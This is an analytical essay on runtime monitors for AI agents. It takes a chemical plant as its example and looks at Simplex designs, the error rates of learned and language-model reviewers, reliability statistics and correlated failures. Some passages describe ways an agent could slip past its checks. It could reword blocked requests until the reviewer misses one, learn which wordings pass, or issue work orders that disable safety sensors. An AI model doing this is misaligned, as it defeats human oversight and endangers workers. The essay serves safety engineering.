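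### The four conditions

The safety argument for all of these systems rests on the same four conditions.

1. **The danger is measurable.** Sensors can tell whether the system is still in the recoverable set. Sha and colleagues state this as an assumption.
2. **The monitor is verified.** It detects every departure that it is supposed to detect, and faults in the untrusted component cannot corrupt it.
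3. **The fallback works** from every state in which the switch might call on it.
4. **There is enough time** to notice the problem, switch and recover. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, report that existing methods for designing fallback controllers do not take a deadline for recovery into account.

All four are compatible with a learned controller but not with a learned monitor. If the vehicle's distance check is replaced with a network that misses two obstacles in a hundred, then on those two occasions the learned controller stays in charge as the vehicle leaves the recoverable set, and nothing applies the brakes, even if they work perfectly. Under NASA's framework, the engineer can no longer prove that the fallback can handle every state the untrusted controller might leave behind. The engineer can claim only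 that the system is safe unless the monitor misses something, and the value of that claim depends on how often it does.

Simplex therefore allows an unverified component to act under a verified check, whereas the batch plant's operators want credit for a check that is itself unverified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, keeps the Simplex arrangement. It places a learned controller under a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller, and proposes using language models as constrained assistants whose output is independently checked wherever possible.

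ASTM requires the monitor to be "assured", which means that sufficient evidence shows an acceptable level of rigour. A small classifier developed under ED-324 might one day meet that definition for a level C function, but a language model has no comparable way to meet it.

### Simplex for an agent

The plant could still use Simplex for its agent, with the gate of fixed rules as the monitor. This works well for the runaway reaction because a thermometer measures the danger and the fallback is to cut the heating. Suppose the reactor warms by at most 2 °C per minute, the monitor checks every 30 seconds, and the contents gain another 3 °C after the heating goes off. To keep the reactor below 120 °C, the fallback has to take over by 120 − 3 − 1 = 116 °C, so the shutdown system's limit of 115 °C leaves a margin of 1 °C.

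Periodic checks are enough for a vehicle's speed, which changes gradually, but an agent's command can open a closed valve in the plant in one step. The gate therefore has to check each command before it takes effect, as in Sha's version of the rule, and it has to check the resulting state as well as the command. For example, valves A and B might both be on the permitted list, even though opening them together would mix two chemicals that react violently. A gate that checks only the list would allow both commands, so it has to work out the resulting valve positions to reject the second.

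Sha's example of a sorting program shows when such checks are most powerful. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple checker confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list again. This works because checking is much easier than sorting and a wrong list does no harm before anyone uses it. An agent's draft production schedule is similar in both respects, at least for rules that people can write down. An open valve is different because solvent is already flowing by the time the check happens.

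For a system that moves between discrete states, Sha and colleagues measure this difference as a safety margin, the smallest number of hazardous states the system must pass through between normal operation and an accident. A childproof cap on a medicine bottle adds one such state, because a child has to push the cap down before turning it. The transfer line has almost no margin, since a single command sends solvent towards the crew and no fallback can bring it back. The plant could add margin by making the agent reserve the route first, then sounding a horn beside the line for two minutes before opening the valve. The crew could press a stop button during those two minutes. This would help regardless of what the learned reviewer had decided, but it relies on the crew hearing the horn.

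The plant's biggest problem with the transfer line is measuring the danger. No sensor reports that people are working there, so a fixed rule cannot determine whether opening the valve would take the plant outside the recoverable set. A lock that reports its position would solve this. Without one, the evidence is the sentence in the shift log, which only the learned reviewer is likely to interpret correctly.

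A safe fallback can also be hard to find. Blocking the agent's command is safe only if the plant can stay as it is. If the agent has started a reaction that gives off heat, and the gate blocks the command to open the cooling valve, the reactor will keep getting hotter. The plant would need a verified procedure for finishing or abandoning each recipe from every step at which the gate might intervene.

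Time is less of a problem here because the agent can usually wait while the gate decides, but the situation may change after the decision. If the gate approves a transfer at 14:00 and a crew opens the line at 14:10, moving the valve at 14:20 is dangerous even though the approval was correct when the gate gave it. The gate has to check again immediately before the valve moves, or prevent anyone from starting work on a reserved line.

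Finally, the plant's engineers have to know the limits of what the agent can do between checks, just as NASA's braking proof needs a maximum acceleration. The list of permitted commands sets this limit for valves and setpoints, but this agent can also issue maintenance work orders, which people carry out. It could ask a technician to remove the shutdown system's thermometer for calibration, which would disable the fallback without sending it a command. A fixed rule could forbid the agent to order work on equipment whose tag belongs to the shutdown system, but it would not catch an order to "swap the probe on the reactor jacket" if the technician took that to mean the same thermometer.

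## Learned monitors and the authority they are given

The learned reviewer has a fair chance of catching the order to "swap the probe on the reactor jacket", but it may also let it through, or stop a technician from replacing a harmless gauge. The damage either mistake can do depends mostly on what the plant allows the reviewer to do.

### Two kinds of error

A monitor can miss a hazard, by passing a dangerous situation as safe, or raise a false alarm, by flagging a safe situation as dangerous. Most learned monitors produce a score, and engineers choose how high the score must be to count as an alarm. Lowering this threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. Either error rate means little without the other, because a monitor could avoid missing any hazards by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

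The FAA asked a working group both how much warning the crew needs from a low-speed alert and how designers could minimise nuisance alerts.

The right balance between missed and unwanted interventions depends on what the equipment does. A stick pusher, for example, forces an aircraft's nose down when the wings are about to stall. According to the article *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)*, two computers must agree before it pushes, and failing to push is preferable to pushing inadvertently. Requiring agreement makes an unwanted push much less likely, but it makes a missed stall more likely because one faulty computer can prevent the push.

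### Four grants of authority

The batch plant could give its reviewer any of these powers:

| Authority | Example | Effect of a missed hazard | Effect of a false alarm | Integrity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a human | The reviewer comments on a transfer and the operator decides | The operator may trust a wrong all-clear | The operator may learn to ignore warnings | Depends on how far the plant relies on the advice |
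| Add a block that nothing else required | The reviewer can stop a transfer that the gate has passed | The transfer goes ahead, as it would have anyway | A needed action may not happen | Set by the worst effect of an unwanted block |
| Release an action that would otherwise be held | The gate holds every transfer until the reviewer confirms that the line is clear | Solvent reaches the crew because of the reviewer | The transfer waits | That of the confirmation it replaces |
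| Override a fixed rule | The reviewer can allow a setpoint that the gate rejected | The rule's protection is lost | The rule still applies | At least that of the rule |

The power to block and the power to release are easy to confuse, because the reviewer's verdict is "approved" in both cases. The difference is what would happen to the agent's action if the reviewer were switched off. If the action would go ahead, the reviewer can only add a block, whereas if it would wait, the reviewer is releasing it.

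US federal train-control regulations (eCFR) set a strict rule for releases, called the closed loop principle. The system must verify that every condition for a permissive action is present before the action starts, and keep verifying this while the action continues. The regulations contrast this with permitting an action because no failure has been detected. A reviewer that finds no mention of a crew in the shift log has not verified that the line is clear, because the supervisor may not have written anything down.

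Advice can lead to harm even when a person makes the decision, because people can respond badly to a correct warning. According to the FAA's *AC 120-109* (2012), pilots' inappropriate reaction to the first sign of a stall or to the stick pusher was a growing cause of loss-of-control accidents.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using language models in an advisory role. They would predict what a system is likely to do next, while formal methods would still produce the monitors that enforce safety. If the predictions proved unreliable, the monitor would discard them and work as a conventional monitor. The paper includes no experiments to test this proposal.

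He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, confine learning in the monitor to the design stage. They used a learned statistical model to explore simulated runs of an aircraft that a neural network steers along a runway, and to find a sensible limit on its distance from the centreline. Almost every run broke a limit of 30 feet, and about half broke a limit of 40 feet. In operation, a monitor uses a fixed rule to check whether the aircraft stays within the chosen limit. An inspector can read that rule, although its limit came from a learned model.

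### Does a block-only monitor need certification?

A plant's operator might argue that a reviewer that can only block actions needs no certification. The plant carries out only actions that both the gate and the reviewer allow, so however bad the reviewer is, the plant will never carry out an action that the gate would have refused. By this argument, if the plant was safe enough before the reviewer was added, it still is, and the assessor can ignore the reviewer's training, data and error rate.

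This would avoid nearly all the obstacles in the standards, and the set theory is correct. But it treats actions one at a time and assumes the people and rules around the reviewer stay the same.

US law does not accept such an argument for trains. Positive train control (PTC) stops a train whose driver fails to obey a signal or a speed limit. A railway may add PTC to its existing signals as a "non-vital overlay", which need not be built to the law's safety principles. The railway must still show that the overlay removes at least 80% of the risk of the accidents it is meant to prevent, counting "all effects of the change". The 80% target is for a system with a defined safety purpose, so it would be odd to apply it to an optional reviewer, but the duty to count side effects makes sense for both.

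One side effect is that the reviewer may block an action the plant needs. Suppose the agent opens a valve to fill a tank, and the reviewer then stops it from closing the valve because of a log entry that reads "leave the valve on tank 4 alone, it's sticking". The tank overflows. The gate alone would have allowed both actions, so the danger comes from the reviewer allowing the first and blocking the second. One remedy is to list the actions that make the plant safer, such as closing a feed or cutting the heating, and let them bypass the reviewer. The shutdown system takes no commands from the reviewer anyway. The bypass is a good remedy if the hazard study can settle the list in advance, but closing a valve is not safe in every state of the plant.

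A stop can also be dangerous. TBX's *AD 2026-12-01*, a company blog post on an FAA safety order, describes a stall protection system on the Pilatus PC-12 that could activate at the wrong moment during an approach. A car that brakes hard on a motorway needlessly may be hit from behind. Designers can choose a gentler response or require two monitors to agree. If a false stop could still hurt someone, they have to treat the power to stop as a function with its own safety requirements, just as a runway camera that can abort a landing needs a higher assurance level than one that only sounds a warning.

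Operators may pay less attention once they know that a reviewer is checking the agent. Suppose that, without a reviewer, they stop 80 of every 100 dangerous proposals, so 20 get through. The plant then adds a reviewer that blocks 60 of the 100. The operators now have to stop at least 20 of the other 40 to keep the plant as safe as it was. If they pay less attention and stop only 16, 24 get through. The proposals that the reviewer misses may also be harder for operators to recognise.

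Measuring operators' alertness is a better response than telling them to stay alert. One way to measure it is to insert harmless test proposals before and after the reviewer is introduced. The US train rules similarly require railways to record their assumptions about human performance in a form that they can later compare with experience.

Finally, the plant may drop other rules because it has the reviewer. Railways have considered a similar change. Normally a train has to slow down when it passes a signal warning of a stop signal further ahead. In a study published by the FRA (2019), the US railway regulator, researchers analysed the safety of removing that speed limit for trains with working PTC. A train could keep its authorised speed as long as it could still stop in time. That change was proposed openly, but the batch plant might make its change informally, by no longer asking for a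 second signature on transfers because "the reviewer reads the log anyway". The reviewer would then effectively be releasing transfers, although nobody had changed its software.

The reply is to freeze the rules that made the plant safe without the reviewer, and to reassess the plant before removing any of them. US law similarly holds a train-control system to a stricter test if it replaces or materially changes the existing method of operation than if it is an overlay. To meet the stricter test, the railway must establish with a high degree of confidence that any new hazards the system introduces have been dealt with.

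So the block-only argument holds in a narrower form. If nobody relies on the reviewer to recognise danger, an assessor need not evaluate how well it does so, but must still examine how its blocks could affect the plant and the operators.

### Synergistic Simplex

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and lets a learned component relax a fixed rule. It builds on the group's earlier design, Perception Simplex, for a car whose neural network may overlook obstacles. In that design, a conventional program looks for obstacles in the measurements of a laser scanner (LiDAR). It always finds an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. This guarantee determines a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so the car also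 brakes for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

In the new design, a learned lane detector gives the trusted monitor the obstacle's position. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

To decide which learned outputs the monitor may use, the researchers draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from each component to the ones that depend on it. The graph must contain no loops, and all paths must end at the same component, such as the planner. The conditions then concern how a learned component relates to the obstacle detector:

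- If no path of arrows connects the two, the monitor may use the component's output. Lane detection qualifies.
- If the component feeds the obstacle detector, the monitor may not use it, because one fault could defeat both the detector and its monitor.
- If the component depends on the obstacle detector, the researchers exclude it for now, because their model does not cover the loops this could create.

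The proof follows faults along the arrows. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault makes the plan unsafe directly, f₂ the chance that an unguarded obstacle-detection fault does so, and f₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault misleads the trusted monitor. The chance of an unsafe plan is then:

| What is faulty | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
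| Lane detection only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

Perception Simplex guarantees only that an obstacle-detection fault alone does no harm, and the new design keeps that guarantee. If both detectors fail, the new design is worse than the old one. For example, with f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, the chance of an unsafe plan is 0.10 under the old design, 0.28 under the new one and 0.55 with no monitor.

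Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this increase but exclude it from the guarantee. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection in any case, just as it needs working brakes. The comparison is generous, because engineers can test brakes against a specification, whereas the lane detector is learned, like the obstacle detector that the design treats as untrusted. The definition of independence also allows both detectors to use the same camera, so glare could cause errors in both at once. In the experiments, both detectors' outputs came from the same end-to-end network.

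When the monitor rejects an action, it also sends the constraint that the action broke back to the learned planner, which then proposes another action. This feedback is easier to justify than information sent the other way, because the car carries out only the verified fallback or an action that has passed the trusted check.

The researchers tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each scenario. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road.

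| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. In a separate test of the feedback to the planner, using another simulator, 29 of 39 runs finished the route instead of ending in an emergency stop.

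These results show that lane information prevents many unnecessary stops. However, the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they did not test the main risk. They also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

The trusted monitor must have its own verified way to detect the danger before a learned output may refine the monitor's response. The plant therefore could not use this design to protect the crew on the transfer line unless it first put a lock on the valve.

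### How well learned monitors detect errors

Recent tests on cars and aircraft indicate how often learned monitors are wrong. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a neural network that finds road users in LiDAR scans. The monitor uses statistics of the network's internal signals over several scans to estimate whether the network has missed anything in the corridor ahead. The network had missed at least one road user in 15% of the 6,019 test scans.

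| Bad scans caught | Good scans with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, 1,000 scans would produce about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones. An alarm would raise the chance that the network had missed something from 15% to only 18%, and a car that braked at every alarm would brake on about 79% of scans. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supervisory signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

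Combining monitors helps, but it also adds false alarms. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put three monitors around a small network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 synthetic images, the network was wrong about 20% of the time. Per 1,000 images, the results were:

| Monitor | Errors caught (of 202) | Good images rejected (of 798) |
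|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on the aircraft's position and attitude | 46 | 159 |
| Learned check for unfamiliar brightness, colour or detail | 41 | 150 |
| Learned check of the network's internal signals | 40 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 311 |

The three monitors catch largely different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. Together they still miss half the errors and reject 39% of the good images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

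They also tested damaged images. With slight random noise, the check for unfamiliar images caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. With a moderate frosted blur, there were 386 errors per 1,000 images, and the check caught 60 of them. Its success against one kind of damage is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle another.

Language models did better than simple rules in one driving test. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, describes its planned manoeuvre in words and then produces a path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had other models judge whether the path matched the description. They first excluded one third of the cases because people had judged the descriptions unreliable. Of the 100 remaining paths, 9 were unsafe. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 7 of these and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe paths.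 A fixed rule based on a two-second gap to other road users flagged 4 unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. The two unsafe paths that Claude missed matched their descriptions, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them.

Several of the judges were too slow. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds per verdict, so it could check only about one plan in 38. Jev 1.14, which chooses an answer without writing text, took a tenth of a second and also flagged 7 unsafe paths, but it raised 38 false alarms.

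Yu and colleagues recommend matching the alarm threshold to the monitor's authority. At the strictest threshold, 77% to 88% of alarms were for real mismatches, but the judges caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. This setting suits a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. At the loosest threshold, the judges caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but more than half of the alarms were false, so this setting suits only a minor response such as logging the plan for review.

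Counting errors on single pictures or plans can make a monitor look worse than it would be in use. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car loses track of a stopped vehicle only after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor could wait for an error to persist before raising an alarm. When Yu and colleagues required two flags in a row from a small judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

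There is less evidence on what happens after an alarm. Yu and colleagues judged recorded plans, so no alarm changed how the car drove. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors for automated vehicles and an automatic switch to a conventional fallback, but its evaluation was qualitative and did not cover the switch.

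## Failure probabilities and independence

In Yu and colleagues' driving test, the best language model missed two of the nine unsafe paths. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 55% (at 95% confidence). The batch plant's engineers face the same uncertainty if they want to include the learned reviewer in a risk calculation. They need its probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is any occasion when the agent proposes something dangerous that the reviewer should stop.

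### How many tests a number takes

Suppose the reviewer misses a fraction p of dangerous proposals. The chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer that misses one in a hundred will still catch 100 in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 proves little. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the engineers need a run so long that a reviewer with a miss rate of p would get through it only one time in twenty:

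(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is about 3/p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

| Claimed pfd | Tests with no miss, 95% | Tests with no miss, 99% | Tests with one miss, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | about 300 | about 460 | about 470 |
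| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | about 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | about 47,000 |

The last column is more realistic for a learned reviewer, which will almost certainly miss something. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% meets a claim of 0.1, but has only a 23% chance of passing 29 tests without a miss. The engineers have to decide before testing starts how many misses to allow, or they could keep adding tests until the result looked good. For conventional protection software, a regulator would normally want the fault behind any failure removed, and the test count would then restart from zero.

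Real demands are too rare to supply these numbers. If the agent proposes a dangerous transfer once a month, collecting 300 demands would take 25 years. The engineers would have to use archived shift logs or write new ones, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each log.

### Where testing runs out

The same reasoning applies to a system that runs continuously. If it fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). For λ = 10⁻⁹, aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, this chance falls to 0.05 after three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

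Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from a program whose testers had removed six bugs. According to the trend, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

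Butler and Finelli did find one theoretical exception, a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to show a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. The plant's reviewer is somewhat like this, since it could judge thousands of stored proposals in a day. But they point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program.

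Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Raising that chance to 99% takes 99,000 hours without failure. The observer could start with a more favourable opinion, but would need grounds for it, and a developer's track record is weak evidence. If a vendor's last eight models all met a standard, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it.

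These limits matter most at levels far above what the plant would require of its reviewer. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) write in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that testing can support a pfd down to about 0.0001. For a claim of 0.1 or 0.01, the plant can run enough tests, and the hard part is making them representative.

### What the count assumes

The formula assumes that demands are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the component stays the same. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) requires the inputs in the test record and those in service to have identical distributions, not just similar ones. For example, some industrial software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. A record from a site where that combination never occurred cannot show how reliable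 the software would be at a site where it occurs once a week.

This assumption fails at the plant because the demands change. A new supervisor uses different nicknames for the lines, and a new product adds recipes and alarms. Even if the engineers sample last year's logs carefully, next year's demands will come from a somewhat different distribution.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the gasket note do not count as 300 trials, because a reviewer that misunderstands one may well misunderstand most of them. Ladkin adds that software fits the mathematics best if it returns to the same initial state after every demand. The plant should therefore give the reviewer a fresh context for each proposal rather than one long conversation.

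An agent that adapts to its reviewer is harder to guard against. Suppose the reviewer misses one dangerous proposal in ten, and the agent rewords its request after each block. If the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would get through 65% of the time. An agent trained further on the reviewer's verdicts could succeed more often by learning which wordings pass. A fixed rule that locks a route after one block until a person clears it would stop the retries, but it would not stop the agent from learning from the verdicts in training.

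Finally, the component must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a faulty repair can make a program, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards restores confidence. An update to a language model changes far more than a repair does. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a layer of fixed rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised many more false alarms. The two models ran under slightly different conditions, but Yang attributes most of the difference in misses to the model version.

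The plant might not know the model had changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the model name the service recorded with each call.

A record from actual operation may also omit failures that nobody noticed. Ladkin requires that every failure be detected, including those that did no harm. If the reviewer wrongly approves a transfer while the crew is at lunch, nobody may ever notice the miss, and the log will record it as a success.

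### A complex channel and a simple one

Testing alone supports only modest claims, so engineers combine protections and would like to multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplying them is usually wrong for two complex programs, even if separate teams wrote them. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

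Multiplying two reviewers' failure probabilities can understate how often both fail, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of log entries are hard, and each reviewer misses half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.05, so multiplying gives 0.0025. But even if the two err independently on each entry, both miss a quarter of the hard entries, which is 0.025 of all entries, or ten times as much.

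A team cannot easily rule out overlapping failures by testing. Butler and Finelli give the example of three program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show none, and the team might conclude that the versions were independent.

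Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying is legitimate. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it free of faults, and its required pfd was 0.001. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument then goes as follows:

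1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand *and* B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or not, and this does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

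P(both fail) ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

Hard inputs do not invalidate this result, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on all of A's hard inputs. However, B needs a much stronger property than a low failure rate. "Perfect" means that B will never allow the dangerous event, however long it runs. A proof that B meets its written specification is good evidence of perfection but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in B's acceptance tests refutes the claim that B is perfect.

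The bound also requires that either channel can make the system safe by itself and that the two share almost nothing. For whatever they do share, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the assessor's probability that a common fault defeats both:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

With C = 0.00001, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and a 0.01 chance of imperfection, the total is about 0.00002. The value of C comes from British nuclear practice, which recommends claiming no less than 0.00001 for common causes. Half of the total is therefore a general allowance for doubt, which improving either channel cannot remove.

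Assessors may also be unsure of the figures for A and B. For such cases, Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule that Littlewood derived with Andrey Povyakalo: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure of the figure for A and 90% sure of the figure for B can be 85% sure of their product.

### Rules that cover only part of the danger

The plant's reviewer can serve as A and its gate of fixed rules as B, since either can block an action. Suppose the reviewer's pfd is 0.1 and the probability that the rules contain any fault is 0.01. For the dangers the rules cover, such as too high a setpoint, the bound without C is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

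The gate has no rule that recognises a crew on the transfer line. With respect to that danger it is certainly imperfect, and the bound is just the reviewer's own 0.1. If the rules cover 90% of the dangerous actions the agent proposes, the two parts add up to

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.

About 92% of that comes from the uncovered tenth. The table shows what various improvements would achieve.

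| Case | From covered actions | From uncovered actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules cover 90% | 0.0009 | 0.0100 | 0.011 |
| Same, with rules certain to be perfect | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Same as first row, with half the reviewer's miss rate | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Same as first row, but rules cover 99% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.002 |

Proving the existing rules correct hardly helps, but adding a lock that a rule can check helps a great deal, because the rules then cover a danger they didn't cover before.

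The calculation probably understates the plant's risk, because it assumes that the reviewer does equally well on dangers the rules cover and dangers they don't. Dangers that nobody could write a rule for are likely to be harder to recognise. If the reviewer misses 5% of the covered dangers and 55% of the uncovered ones, its overall pfd is still 0.1, but the total rises to about 0.055. The engineers should therefore test the reviewer separately on the dangers that only it can catch, rather than rely on its overall miss rate.

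Coverage can also be far below 90%. Yang's rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions on two sets of cases, one used to tune the rules and the other to patch them. They missed 53% on a third set, which dealt mostly with cloud systems that the rules did not target. With coverage of 47%, the plant's total would be about 0.053 even if the reviewer did equally well everywhere.

### Common causes

Hardware engineers have long dealt with parts that fail together. Two pressure sensors may both freeze, or the same technician may calibrate both wrongly. The usual allowance is the beta factor (β), the share of a part's failures that have a cause which disables its twin as well. If each of two parts has a pfd of q, the chance that both fail is roughly

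βq + ((1 − β)q)².

For two sensors with q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the probability that both fail is 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 0.0006. Without the common cause it would be 0.0001. The shared term accounts for most of the total, even though only one failure in twenty is shared. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has an annex on estimating β from tables, and the annex was already in the circulated draft (IEC, 1997).

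Design decisions can also create common causes of failure. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfer produced correct commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby regard this as essentially a common-cause failure, because the same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer disabled both the control and the warning.

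The plant's layers can fail together from a cause unrelated to software. If the supervisor forgets to record the job, the reviewer finds nothing in the log, and a rule that checks a permit database may find nothing either. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI agents that vote, where using different models does not help if all of them read the same faulty evidence.

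### How far the errors of language models coincide

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that adding a second learned reviewer from a different company improves reliability much less than we would expect from multiplying the two reviewers' failure probabilities.

Yang's comparison is the closest to the plant's situation. Two judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, counting an escalation to a human as a catch. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. In the beta formula, that corresponds to a β of about 0.46. By Yang's calculation, the pair let through as many dangerous actions as 1.3 independent layers would. Pairing a newly tested DeepSeek model with judges from other companies gave a similar result, 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

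Pairing a judge with the fixed rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of cases and one judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same case 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%. This does not establish that rules and judges fail independently, because none of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed the statistical test for independence that Yang had set in advance. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the failures of such pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No one tried to write actions that would fool both kinds of layer.

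Yang also found that improving a layer may not improve the stack. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but every combination of rules and three judges let through the same actions as before, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

Studies of other tasks show similar overlaps:

- **Law:** in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.
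- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, including the now old GPT-4o, on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- **Trend:** *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among those that share a developer or an architecture.

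The legal result is less discouraging for a plant than it looks, because on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 models was right, and a single reviewer in an oversight stack can be enough to block an action. But if any reviewer can block an action, their false alarms add up too.

If the plant took a vote instead, extra reviewers would soon add little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that positively correlated errors limit how much independent evidence a panel can supply. By the usual formula, n reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.4, ten reviewers are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.5.

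Nobody has settled why the errors coincide. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the overlap came from some cases being hard for every model, depending on the measure of difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points to overlapping training data and shared base models, and concludes that having different vendors is weak evidence of independence. It recommends measuring the correlation, and doing so again whenever one of the models changes.

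### Why a number does not confer a SIL

Suppose the plant correctly shows that its reviewer has a pfd below 0.01. That figure is in the SIL 2 band, but it covers only the reviewer. If the safety function also needs a valve with a pfd of 0.004 and a computer with a pfd of 0.002, the pfd of the whole function could be as high as 0.016, which is only SIL 1.

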